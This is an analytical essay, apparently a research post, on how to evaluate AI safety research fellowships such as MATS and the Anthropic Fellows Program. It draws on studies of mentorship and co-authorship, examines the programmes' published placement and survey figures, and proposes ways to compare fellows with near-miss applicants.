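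This arrangement weakens sponsorship, which depends on an endorsement from someone employers trust. After three hours, the senior researcher doesn't know the fellow well enough to endorse them. The young mentor does, but may not have the reputation to make an endorsement count. The senior researcher can still vouch for the mentor, for instance by telling an employer how accurately the mentor predicted the performance of earlier fellows.

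## Co-authorship, blog posts and independence from the mentor

A fellow can also benefit from a mentor's reputation by co-authoring a paper with them. Doctoral studies seem to disagree about whether such papers help junior researchers. Ma and colleagues found that protégés did best when they worked on topics their mentors had not studied and wrote few papers with them. Two other large studies link early papers with senior scientists to later success. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which papers each study counted and at what career stage.

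### Joint papers in doctoral careers

Ma and colleagues calculated the share of each protégé's career papers that were written with the mentor. Protégés with a higher share had lower odds of winning a prize, entering the academy or becoming a superstar. The paper's text and results table imply different sizes for the drop in prize odds, so only the direction is safe to use. Ma and colleagues suggest that joint papers may make a protégé look dependent on the mentor. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that a student who becomes a "mini-me" of a good mentor still does well, but one who applies the same skills to a new topic does better.

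The share of papers written with the mentor is a poor measure of dependence during training. Suppose two protégés each write five papers with their mentors during the doctorate, and then one writes 95 more without the mentor while the other writes five more. Their shares are 5% and 50%, although they relied on their mentors equally while training. The regression does not adjust for how many papers a protégé wrote. Ma and colleagues also left out citations to papers that protégés wrote with their mentors. A protégé whose best-known work was a joint paper gets no credit for it, and so is less likely to reach the top quarter for citations, as superstars must. This is consistent with the drop being steepest for superstars.

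Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, followed 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics who kept publishing for at least 20 years. They defined a "top scientist" as anyone among the 5% most cited in their discipline in a given year. Among juniors who were outside the top tenth for papers, citations and institutional prestige in their first three years, 27.2% of those who had written at least one early paper with a top scientist were top scientists themselves in year 20, compared with 15.7% of the rest.

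Li and colleagues then matched 4,875 pairs of juniors with similar early papers, citations and institutions, where only one of each pair had a top coauthor. Not counting the early papers, the one with the top coauthor later got 15% to 38% more citations on average, depending on the discipline, and also wrote with top scientists more often. Li and colleagues think the collaboration itself is the likelier cause, but they can't rule out that top scientists attract the best students. The effect in their regressions is smaller, with odds ratios of 1.14 to 1.19. That would raise a 15.7% chance of becoming a top scientist to about 18%, so most of the raw gap probably has other causes.

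Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, asked whether scientists can publish in Nature as senior authors if they have never published there before. They used 6.1 million papers in 386 journals and treated the last-named author as the senior one. Their measure works like this:

1. Take the last authors who are in that position in a journal for the first time. Divide the number who had appeared there before as junior authors ("chaperoned") by the number who had never appeared there ("new").
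2. Shuffle the order of names on every paper and calculate the same ratio.
3. Divide the real ratio by the shuffled one. A result above 1 means that scientists move from junior to senior author in that journal more often than chance would produce.

If a journal had 30 chaperoned and 20 new last authors, the real ratio would be 1.5. If shuffling gave a ratio of 0.9, dividing 1.5 by 0.9 would give about 1.7, the average for multidisciplinary journals such as Nature and Science. The average was 1.4 in biology, 1.2 in medicine, 1.0 in chemistry, 0.9 in physics and 0.7 in mathematics, where authors usually list themselves alphabetically.

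In Nature, a scientist's chance of later becoming a last author rose from 10% after one junior paper to nearly 20% after four. In Physical Review D, a specialist physics journal, the chance stayed at 25% however many junior papers the scientist had. Sekara and colleagues think juniors learn unwritten skills, such as how to pitch a result to a journal and deal with its editors. But they had no data on rejected papers, and they stress that they did not set out to test mentoring. The pattern could also arise because scientists from labs that often publish in Nature go on to run similar labs.

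### How far the findings conflict

Computer science is the nearest discipline to most alignment work. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, divided 3,401 computer scientists into three groups by how quickly they stopped publishing with their advisors after graduation. Five years later, those who stopped almost at once had 2,311 citations on average, compared with 1,622 for those who continued. Even the first group had written 49% of their doctoral papers with their advisors, compared with 61% and 69% for the other two groups. The groups already differed before graduation, so able students may both become independent sooner and get cited more.

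Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, studied about half a million mentoring records from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. In chemistry and neuroscience, writing papers with the mentor after the first five years was associated with lower career impact. In physics, lower impact was associated with writing too many papers with the mentor during the first five years. In all three fields, protégés who worked with more of their mentor's other collaborators did better.

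| Study | Joint work it counted | Link with later success |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | At least one paper with a top scientist in the first three years | Positive |
| Sekara and colleagues | Earlier junior papers in the same journal | Positive in biology, medicine and multidisciplinary journals |
| Zeng and colleagues | Share of training-period papers written with the mentor | Slightly negative after training |
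| Rosenfeld and Maksimov | Share written with the advisor in each year after graduation | Negative |
| Xing and colleagues | Number written with the mentor, early and late | Negative, with timing that depends on the field |
| Ma and colleagues | Share written with the mentor over a whole career | Negative |

The same person can fit every row. A chemist who writes three early papers with an eminent mentor and 40 later ones without has a top coauthor at the start but shares only 7% of their career papers with the mentor. The negative link that Zeng and colleagues found with publishing after training is also very small. Protégés who wrote a 10 percentage point higher share of their training papers with their mentor were only about 0.1 points less likely to publish in a highly cited journal in the five years after training. Those who did publish there had about 4% fewer such papers.

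The studies disagree more about topics. In Ma's regression, protégés did better the further their topics were from the mentor's. Xing and colleagues, who include Ma, found that impact peaked at a moderate distance. They measured distance by linking any two papers that a third paper cited, then averaging the number of steps between the mentor's papers and the protégé's. The peak also appeared when they used the papers' text to measure distance. Highly cited protégés often started on the mentor's secondary topics, where the mentor published relatively little, and later moved to their own.

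The regressions in Xing's study cover only people with careers of at least 30 years. They would exclude someone who became independent too early, failed and left research, so early independence could do more harm than it appears to. This is a bigger worry for a newcomer on a twelve-week placement than for a protégé with five years to recover.

### One paper in three months

A fellow who writes one paper, with the mentor, has co-authored 100% of their papers with the mentor. That share would suggest dependence over ten years, but over three months it follows from the length of the programme. Since nearly every fellow has the same share, an evaluator can't use it to tell which of them could work alone. An evaluator who applied Ma's result here would mark down nearly every fellow for doing what the fellowship asked.

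Continued joint work is just as hard to interpret. A fellow who gets an extension usually keeps working with the same mentor, and one who joins the mentor's team will keep writing papers with them as part of the job. Rosenfeld and Maksimov's method would rank both among the least independent researchers, although an employer may have hired the second for their good judgement.

The author list also doesn't show who made the decisions. When a mentor pitches the project, as at Anthropic, one fellow might carry it out as pitched, while another might find that the first experiment can't answer the question and design a better one. Both papers would list a fellow first and a mentor last. The mentor knows who made the main choices, so a short note from them saying so would be more informative than the author order.

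But mentors may not judge independence neutrally. Ma and colleagues cite a 1981 study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly said their most successful protégés were the ones whose careers were essentially identical to their own. MATS bases its extensions partly on the mentor's endorsement, so a fellow who advances the mentor's agenda may have an advantage over one who questions it.

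Xing's result suggests that a mentor could pitch a side question they find interesting but have no time for, instead of the next step in their main project. The mentor would still know enough to help, and the fellow would have more room to make decisions. This is only a guess based on evidence from chemists, physicists and neuroscientists with long careers, and a fellow who is new to the field may learn more from a project on which the mentor can spot mistakes at once.

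The benefit that Li and colleagues describe needs only one joint paper, so it could fit into a fellowship. It was largest for juniors with few other advantages, which is encouraging for a fellow from a little-known university. But it requires a mentor who is already widely cited in the field, and a young mentor may not be. The chaperone effect is less likely to carry over, because Sekara and colleagues found it in journals and didn't study machine-learning conferences, and a twelve-week fellowship may end before reviewers return their comments.

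### Publishing on a blog

Much alignment research first appears on LessWrong, a public discussion site, or on its more selective sister site, the Alignment Forum. In a 2024 MATS survey of 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 45% reported writing a LessWrong post during or since the fellowship, making it the most common type of publication. Some had also written conference, workshop or journal papers. Company fellows often publish on the company's own site, and Anthropic points readers to its Alignment Science Blog for a full list of its fellows' projects.

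Fellows can publish a post much sooner than a paper. One researcher who turned a LessWrong post into a preprint estimated that the post took under 20 hours to write and the conversion about 150. The conversion alone would take nearly four weeks of full-time work in a twelve-week fellowship. The researcher thought some of that time, spent on extra writing, figures and citations, had improved the work. AI tools can now do much of the formatting.

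Readers of a post can also reply in public within hours. One commenter on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong discussion of whether to publish in journals, had moved from neuroscience to the site and called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". The commenter treats mathematical rigour as a separate matter, but it is important for a fellow. Journal reviewers have agreed to read the whole paper, whereas commenters choose what to read, so a post with no comments may be right, wrong or unread. A MATS alumnus in the 2024 survey worried about writing up a result, getting some upvotes and then finding it had "slipped into oblivion".

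Established researchers also publish without formal review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists work on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. None of it had gone through formal peer review, probably because companies and institutes work to short deadlines. The list includes work from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and GovAI, so a lack of review doesn't show that a fellow's publication is weak.

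A company's internal review doesn't necessarily replace peer review either. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that most feedback from outside the research team was about how papers and posts would look, not whether they were right. The employee thought this affected which projects people were willing to take on. If a fellow at a company publishes nothing, the reason may have little to do with the research.

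### Broken citation trails

Doctoral studies can follow papers through citation databases, but posts are much harder to trace. As of January 2023, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum offered no easy way to cite a post in an academic paper, according to *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*. In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer later asked for a tool to generate references, and suspects that the lack of one partly explains why policy reports ignore research on these sites. Google Scholar has listed some posts from the EA Forum, a related site about doing good effectively. A commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* thinks it found them because academic articles had cited them. If so, a post that no article has cited may never appear in Google Scholar.

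Even a cited post may not help its author. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites a post on types of misalignment but lists its author as "Alignment Forum", so a program that counted citations by author would miss whoever wrote it. By contrast, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explicitly builds on a LessWrong series by Nora Ammann about what counts as evidence in alignment, and turns her ideas into proposed rules for researchers. There seems to be no systematic count of how often papers cite such posts, or how many posts become papers.

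Outside AI, *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (Arrebola, 2017) found a growing number of citations to London School of Economics blogs in scholarly publications. The school's Impact Blog, which covers how research gets used, had the most. Its contributors may be unusually willing to cite blogs, so this isn't a good guide to whether a machine-learning researcher would cite LessWrong.

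Reviews that cover only formal venues miss much of what fellows do. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) includes only peer-reviewed work and leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it calls them central platforms for some communities. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 97.1% appeared at machine-learning and language-processing venues. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were about AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Fellowships run streams on some of these subjects. The number may be low partly because few people work on them, but a fellow whose control research appeared only on a blog would not be counted.

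### Which measures still mean something

Citation counts partly reflect where a fellow worked. Between 2020 and March 2025, company papers on generative AI averaged about 78 citations and university papers 22, according to figures in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Companies' better computing, stronger staff and larger audiences could all contribute to the gap. Comparing the citations of a fellow at Anthropic with those of a fellow at a small nonprofit would therefore be misleading. It's fairer to compare a fellow's paper with others from the same mentor or team in the same year, and to leave out blog posts because their citations are patchy.

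Acceptance at a good conference still means that outside reviewers read the work and thought it good enough. It can also help a fellow get hired. One alumnus in the MATS survey credited a workshop paper and the skills gained for a job in alignment. Having no accepted paper means little, especially in the first year or for a fellow who chose to publish on a forum.

The fellow's later collaborators are more informative. The protégés Xing studied did better when they worked with their mentor's collaborators, and Zeng and colleagues found something similar for protégés who kept up ties with coauthors from their joint papers with the mentor. In the MATS survey, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through the programme. A new project with one of these people a year or two later is a better sign than the meeting itself.

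The best evidence of a fellow's independence is the first project they choose after the fellowship. If the question was their own and they didn't need the mentor to carry it out, it doesn't matter whether the project ended up as a paper or a blog post. It also doesn't matter if the mentor is a coauthor, as long as someone can say who chose the question. An evaluator can then check whether anyone else built on the result, for instance by using the code or repeating the experiment, and read that work instead of counting citations.

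A fellowship can look for early signs of independence before it ends. Each fellow could spend about 20 hours, or about 4% of a twelve-week fellowship, on a short post that tests an idea of their own, with no help from the mentor until the draft is finished. A doctoral student might wait years for a first publication without the advisor, but a fellow could publish a post in a week, and the mentor could see how the fellow chooses a question.

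## What the fellowships' own figures show

Few fellowships report how independent their fellows become. They mostly publish simpler figures, such as the share of alumni who work in AI safety or have published something. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program have each published such figures more than once, and both programs' figures are lower now than at the start of 2026.

The oldest figure in the table is from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni of its first four programmes. The next oldest are from calls for applications by MATS and Anthropic that closed in January 2026. By that autumn, both organisations were giving new figures.

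| Source | Outcome | Share | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | Works on alignment, in a job or independently | 78% | 72 respondents, who were 46% of alumni |
| MATS, January 2026 | Works directly in AI safety or security | About 80% | Alumni, with no cut-off date; 446 fellows had taken part |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Works in AI alignment, transparency or security | 75% | Alumni from before 2026, number not given |
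| Anthropic, January 2026 | Produced a paper | Over 80% | Previous cohorts, number not given |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Got a full-time offer | Over 40% | Previous cohorts, number not given |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Published work from the fellowship | Over 65% | More than 200 fellows |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Joined Anthropic full-time | Over 35% | Past cohorts, number not given |

### Lower rates in bigger programmes

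Anthropic may not be hiring a smaller share of its fellows. The earlier figure is for offers, and the later one is for people who joined. If 40 of every 100 fellows got an offer and 35 accepted, both figures could be true of the same cohort. The wording on papers also changed, from producing a paper to publishing work, and some finished papers are never published. But the new wording probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 80% to 65%.

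Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the responses. Of the 73 people who had last taken part in the fourth to seventh programmes, 77% reported a publication since MATS. Of the 33 from the eighth, 36% did. (MATS counted a blank answer as no publication, so both figures may be too low.)

A fast-growing programme always has many recent fellows, who lower its overall publication rate because they have had less time to publish. Suppose 120 of Anthropic's 200 fellows finished long enough ago for 80% of them to have published, and 34 of the 80 more recent fellows have published so far. The overall rate would be 130 out of 200, or 65%, even if each cohort does as well as the last one did at the same stage.

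Growth can also change who gets in. Anthropic's pilot had 10 to 15 places, and a larger programme probably has to accept lower-ranked applicants. These extra fellows could gain more from the programme than the first ones did. Suppose 90% of the first cohort end up in safety work and 80% would have done so anyway, while in a later cohort 60% do and 30% would have. The placement rate has fallen by a third, but the treatment effect has tripled, from 10 percentage points to 30. The effect could also shrink if the extra fellows need more help than their mentors have time to give.

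The number of jobs also limits how many fellows can be placed. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. If three quarters of the lower number went on to work in the field, it would have to take in 1,500 more people in about a year. Employers who can't supervise many juniors are unlikely to create that many jobs, so placement rates could fall across the field even if the teaching improved.

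The drop at MATS, from about 80% to 75%, is harder to interpret because it is small. It amounts to about 22 people if both figures describe roughly the same group of 446. Rounding or the change in how MATS describes the field could explain some of it. People also leave any field over time. In the NIH study, some doctors who attended the programme left research, and so did some who did not attend.

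MATS also publishes running totals, which rose between January and autumn 2026 from over 150 papers to over 215, and from over 7,400 citations to over 17,000. Such totals can hardly go down, and citations probably grew faster than papers because older papers keep collecting them. Some of the papers might have appeared without MATS, since many mentors were already working on the same subjects.

### The alumni who did not answer

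The 2024 survey is the only one in the table with a response rate, which lets an outsider work out how far the missing alumni could change the result:

1. If 72 people were 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not answer.
2. Of the 72 who answered, 78%, or 56 people, did alignment work.
3. If none of the missing 85 did alignment work, the true share was 56 out of 157, or 36%.
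4. If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%.

Neither extreme is likely. If half of the alumni who didn't answer did alignment work, the true share was 63%. The range is 54 points wide because 54% of alumni didn't answer. In any survey, the range is as wide as the percentage of people who didn't answer, so narrowing it to 10 points takes a 90% response rate.

People who left the field may be less likely to answer the survey, which would make 78% too high. One of the 72 respondents was working on AI capabilities, meaning research to make systems more powerful. Two more alumni of these programmes who were doing so answered only in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Survey researchers sometimes treat late answers as evidence about people who never answer. These two suggest that 78% is too high, but only weakly, because several other alumni also answered late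 and MATS doesn't report what they were doing.

MATS could have narrowed the range with little effort. If it had picked 20 of the 85 at random, looked up their jobs and found that 10 worked in alignment, the estimate for all alumni would have been 63%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 73%.

The result depends almost as much on what counts as alignment work as on the missing answers. The 78% combines 49% working or interning on alignment and 29% doing research independently. An independent researcher may have a good grant and a clear plan, or may be between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety posts for years and found living on short grants too stressful. Counting only people with a job or internship leaves 35 of the 72, and the range becomes 22% to 76%.

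### Following alumni on LinkedIn

Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* avoids the problem of missing answers by using public profiles. Its dataset covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, Pivotal and the Cambridge fellowship ERA. About 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, close to the share MATS claimed for its own alumni. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide what counted as AI safety, and describes it as directional.

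These data also leave out many alumni, because they include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates to be between a third and a half of the total. If the data cover half of alumni, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and if they cover a third, from 27% to 93%. A reader pointed out that Clay found 218 MATS profiles when MATS had reported 446 alumni, and suspected that people who leave AI stop listing the fellowship. Some senior researchers may also remove it to get fewer messages from strangers.

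The dataset is more useful for showing how often people do several fellowships:

| | Alumni found | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |

In total, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 13 had done others both before and after. If one of these people now has a safety job, each programme can count it as a success. Adding up the placements that different fellowships report would therefore count some people more than once.

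A placement figure also depends on whether a second fellowship counts as working in AI safety. This could matter a good deal for ERA, since a fifth of its alumni in the data went on to another fellowship. ERA doesn't publish a placement rate. Its *Alumni outcomes* has testimonials from twelve fellows and names 27 alumni with their employers, out of more than 200 fellows. Those 27 have gone to places such as the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, but ERA chose whom to list.

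It doesn't seem very efficient to Clay for over 10% of alumni to do another fellowship. One commenter, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, compared it to students taking several internships. Some people may need more than three months to change fields, so a second fellowship serves as an extension. Others may have looked for work without finding any. The profiles don't show which explanation applies, and the two have opposite implications for how well the first fellowship worked.

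### What alumni think helped

In the 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had contributed to what they did next. There were 123 respondents. MATS doesn't give a response rate, but with 446 fellows by January 2026 it was probably around 30%. The answers were:

| What MATS did for them | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened their résumé | 30 |
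| Gave them professional connections | 24 |
| Led to a reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Provided one-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

MATS published these counts in an unsigned analysis, and its written summary doesn't match them well. According to the summary, alumni mostly credited connections and validation, and named skill less often. But skill comes first in the table, with 32 mentions. The summary is right only if résumé, connections and references are counted together, which gives 75 mentions. People could name several options, so those 75 mentions may have come from as few as 30 people. If the survey had also split skill into three options, such as coding, experimental design and writing, skill might have come out ahead.

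The employment figures in the same analysis have a bigger problem. Across all the cohorts, about 95% of respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced models, so at least three quarters would have to be in both categories. The summary also gives a different share at safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. Until MATS explains how it sorted employers, these figures are not reliable as placement rates.

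In the 2024 survey, respondents also cited improved skills slightly more often than a record employers could recognise. Of the about 39 respondents who had applied for a job and got past the first round, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills and 38% said it had given them such a record, a difference of about four people. Only 8% said MATS had not contributed.

Alumni credit both teaching and sponsorship, and neither survey shows which mattered more. Alumni may well underestimate sponsorship, because they seldom hear a mentor recommend them but do notice when they learn to run an experiment. Participants rated a recent MATS programme 9.4 out of 10 on average, but high ratings did not indicate better skills in Feldon's boot-camp study.

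The 2024 respondents' comments about mentors are more specific, and they fit the evidence on young mentors. Mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience, while those who provided the most value had more of both. Among respondents, 82% described the other fellows as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

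Some alumni thought that MATS had set them back in some way. One thought they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine-learning job, and another that their relationship with a PhD supervisor had suffered slightly. A third would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that this was a change for the better. A placement rate would count that third case as a success whether or not the change turned out well.

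### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited what 17 training programmes had published about their results. The programmes include MATS, LASR Labs, Astra, the Anthropic Fellows Program and some shorter or part-time courses. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the programme's live page.

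| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

Some of the highest figures had the least supporting evidence. LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy, reported 70% in an appeal for donations, but included the counts (58 of 83). BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reported that 25% of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months but didn't define the term.

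Thomas-Walters also found that the programmes with the most money tended to share the least detail. By contrast, AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had probably done so because it was struggling to raise money, whereas better-funded programmes had little reason to. That would explain the pattern, but it still leaves outsiders with less information about those programmes. MATS is an exception, since Kidd describes it as the best-funded of these programmes and Thomas-Walters found it one of the most open.

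Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on asking its participants. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines the two answers, and "possibly" can mean a small chance. A paper written at MATS would also rarely exist without MATS, so participants could give these answers even if the programme did little to improve their work. A better question is whether the same person would have written something as good elsewhere.

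Thomas-Walters worried more about another answer, in which 30% of respondents said they would have come for nothing, at a time when the stipend was $4,800 a month. The worry is that people that motivated would probably have found their way into alignment anyway, so MATS may be reporting a selection effect as if it were a treatment effect. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the answer measures how much people wanted to come, and someone very keen may still have no other route to a mentor. The other 70% may have been just as committed but needed the money to live on.

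Kidd answered that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they get hired. Kidd argued that the best applicants would presumably have gone somewhere better if they could. That shows only that MATS was their best option that season, and some of them might have had a good offer six months later. If speed is the aim, the share of alumni in the field is the wrong measure, because it combines people who would have entered later anyway with people who would never have entered. The survey's closest evidence on speed is that 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

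In the discussion after the audit, Kidd pointed out that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. So a programme that has published no comparison may still have been through a serious review, but outsiders can't check that review and other fellowships can't learn from it. A commenter added that a funder choosing between grants has a different question to answer from an evaluator measuring what one programme caused. A grant can be the best available even if nobody knows how many careers it changed. Neither kind of review would help much with displacement unless it also covered the people employers would otherwise have hired.

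ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training courses, released an impact assessment in response to the audit. It had written the assessment for a funding application. According to its reply, the assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for the alumni who didn't answer, the full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the courses ran. It has no comparison group yet but aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

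## How to choose a comparison group

Any oversubscribed fellowship could copy ML4Good's plan to follow up rejected applicants. Such a programme already has scores and contact details for people who wanted the same thing as its fellows at the same time. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 600 reached the last stage, according to MATS. About 120 got offers, and 63 near-miss applicants (people who almost got in) went on a waiting list.

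A fellowship can choose a comparison group in several ways. The easiest is to use records the programme already holds, and the hardest is to change who gets a place.

### Following up near-miss applicants

Thomas-Walters proposed a version of this that a programme could run on past cohorts:

1. List the fellows and the near-miss applicants as they stood on the day of the first offers.
2. Fix the outcomes before looking at anyone's career. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications second.
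3. Look up both groups in the same way, from public profiles and publication records. Ideally someone removes the fellowship from each profile first, so that whoever judges the jobs doesn't know who got in.
4. Compare the two groups.

The difference in outcomes between the fellows and the comparison group is the treatment effect plus a selection effect, because the programme chose the fellows over the others for a reason. If selection is mostly random, the selection effect is small and the comparison is nearly fair.

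Selection at MATS does look noisy. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows in three successive cohorts. (The accompanying summary gives the range as under 25%, which doesn't fit two of the three.) These figures are probably too high, because a model with several inputs always fits some of the chance variation in a small group. The 8% comes from a cohort of 57 fellows and a model that seems to have had five inputs, and five columns of random numbers would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people. The models for the later cohorts seem to have had nine inputs. After the standard correction for this, the three figures become roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

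Comparing only fellows can also cause the opposite error, by making application data look less useful than they would among all applicants. Only people who got in have ratings, and someone who got in despite a weak application was probably strong in a way the data don't record. This may partly explain why the coding test at MATS predicted who got in, across three cohorts, but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings.

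As another measure of noise, Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of how promising 60 junior researchers seemed. The average hardly moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. If those changes were independent, two people who started half a point apart would have swapped places about 40% of the time, and two people who started a point apart about 30%. So the order just around a cut-off means little, as Thomas-Walters argues, but a gap of a point or more is still informative.

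Even when selection is noisy, a gap between fellows and waitlisted applicants can be misleading. Suppose application scores explain 20% of the variation in later outcomes, and the waitlisted applicants scored half a standard deviation below the fellows on average. They would then do about 0.22 standard deviations worse even if the fellowship had no effect. If 65% of the fellows ended up in safety jobs, about 56% of the waitlisted applicants would too, and an evaluator could mistake that nine-percentage-point gap for an effect of the fellowship.

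One way to estimate this bias is to compare the waitlisted applicants with the group ranked just below them. Neither group attended, so a nine-point gap between them would suggest that selection also accounts for about nine points of the gap between the waitlisted applicants and the fellows.

A near-miss comparison is better at ruling out large effects than at measuring small ones. If fellows and near-miss applicants have similar outcomes, the programme probably didn't redirect many people, unless many of the near-miss applicants got into another fellowship. The evaluator should therefore record which of them did.

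### What rejection does to the people who are rejected

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, made this kind of comparison using a Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. The funder ranks applicants by score and gives €250,000 to everyone above a cutoff. In each of many competitions, Bol and colleagues compared the two applicants just above the cutoff with the two just below it, and followed them for over a decade.

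| Outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next, mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

They also compared applicants at other neighbouring ranks. The chance of winning a mid-career grant jumped only at the funding line, so general differences in ability between neighbours are unlikely to explain the jump.

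But publications and citations were not measurably higher for winners just above the funding cutoff than for applicants just below it. The grant changed careers without any measurable change in research. A fellowship could do the same, and an evaluator who looked only at jobs would not notice that research had stayed the same.

Any near-miss study can mislead if rejection discourages people from applying again. If the narrow losers had applied for the next grant as often as the winners, and succeeded at the same rate as the losers who did apply, about 15% would have won it instead of 10%. So roughly a third of the gap between winners and losers comes from losers who didn't apply again. If some near-miss applicants to a fellowship give up on AI safety because they were rejected, the gap combines the programme's effect on fellows with the effect of rejection. Nobody would have been discouraged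 if the programme had never existed, so the gap overstates its benefit to the field.

The Dutch result may be larger than usual. A replication covering 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America found that 20% of narrow winners later won another grant, compared with 18% of narrow losers. As in the Dutch study, winners were more likely to apply again.

### Permission to use application data

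Applicants gave a programme their data so that it could choose fellows, and research on their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters thinks a programme that wants to use old scores needs either fresh consent or a documented assessment of its legitimate interests, which UK and EU data protection law allows as an alternative to consent. The analyst should work with coded records instead of names, and the results should not describe any individual.

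Asking past applicants for consent brings back the problem of missing answers, because people who left the field or resent the rejection are less likely to reply. For new cohorts, Thomas-Walters recommends a consent checkbox on the application form. Applicants tick it before they know the decision, so the decision can't affect who agrees.

### Using the scores themselves

Regression discontinuity improves on a plain near-miss comparison by accounting for the tendency of people with better scores to do better anyway. The analyst plots the outcome against the application score, fits one trend to the people above the cut-off and another to those below, and measures the jump between the two lines at the cut-off. That jump is the effect of getting in. The method works only if the score decides who gets in and nobody can adjust scores to admit a favoured applicant.

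Most fellowships don't have a single admissions cut-off. MATS used a score to choose about 600 people for the last stage in summer 2026, but streams ranked almost none of the applicants who had only just scored high enough to reach it. Passing that cut-off barely changed an applicant's chance of a place, so comparing people just above and below it would reveal little about the fellowship's effect. The useful cut-off is between the last person each stream admitted and the first it didn't. An analyst could count how many places each applicant ranked above or below their stream's cut-off and then combine the streams.

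*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) uses a similar method to study Start-Up Chile, a government programme organised much like a fellowship. It brings about 100 young companies at a time to Santiago for six months and gives each one shared office space and about $40,000. Outside judges score the applications, and the programme usually takes the top 100.

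The line did not fully determine which companies took part. The funding agency preferred early-stage companies, and some companies turned down their offers, so others further down the ranking got their places. Ranking just above the line raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. This is called a fuzzy discontinuity, and to estimate the effect of taking part, the analyst has to divide the jump in outcomes by the jump in participation. If taking part raised a company's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, survival would jump by only about 5 points at the line. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that the money and office space helped on their own, but with such a small jump in participation, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

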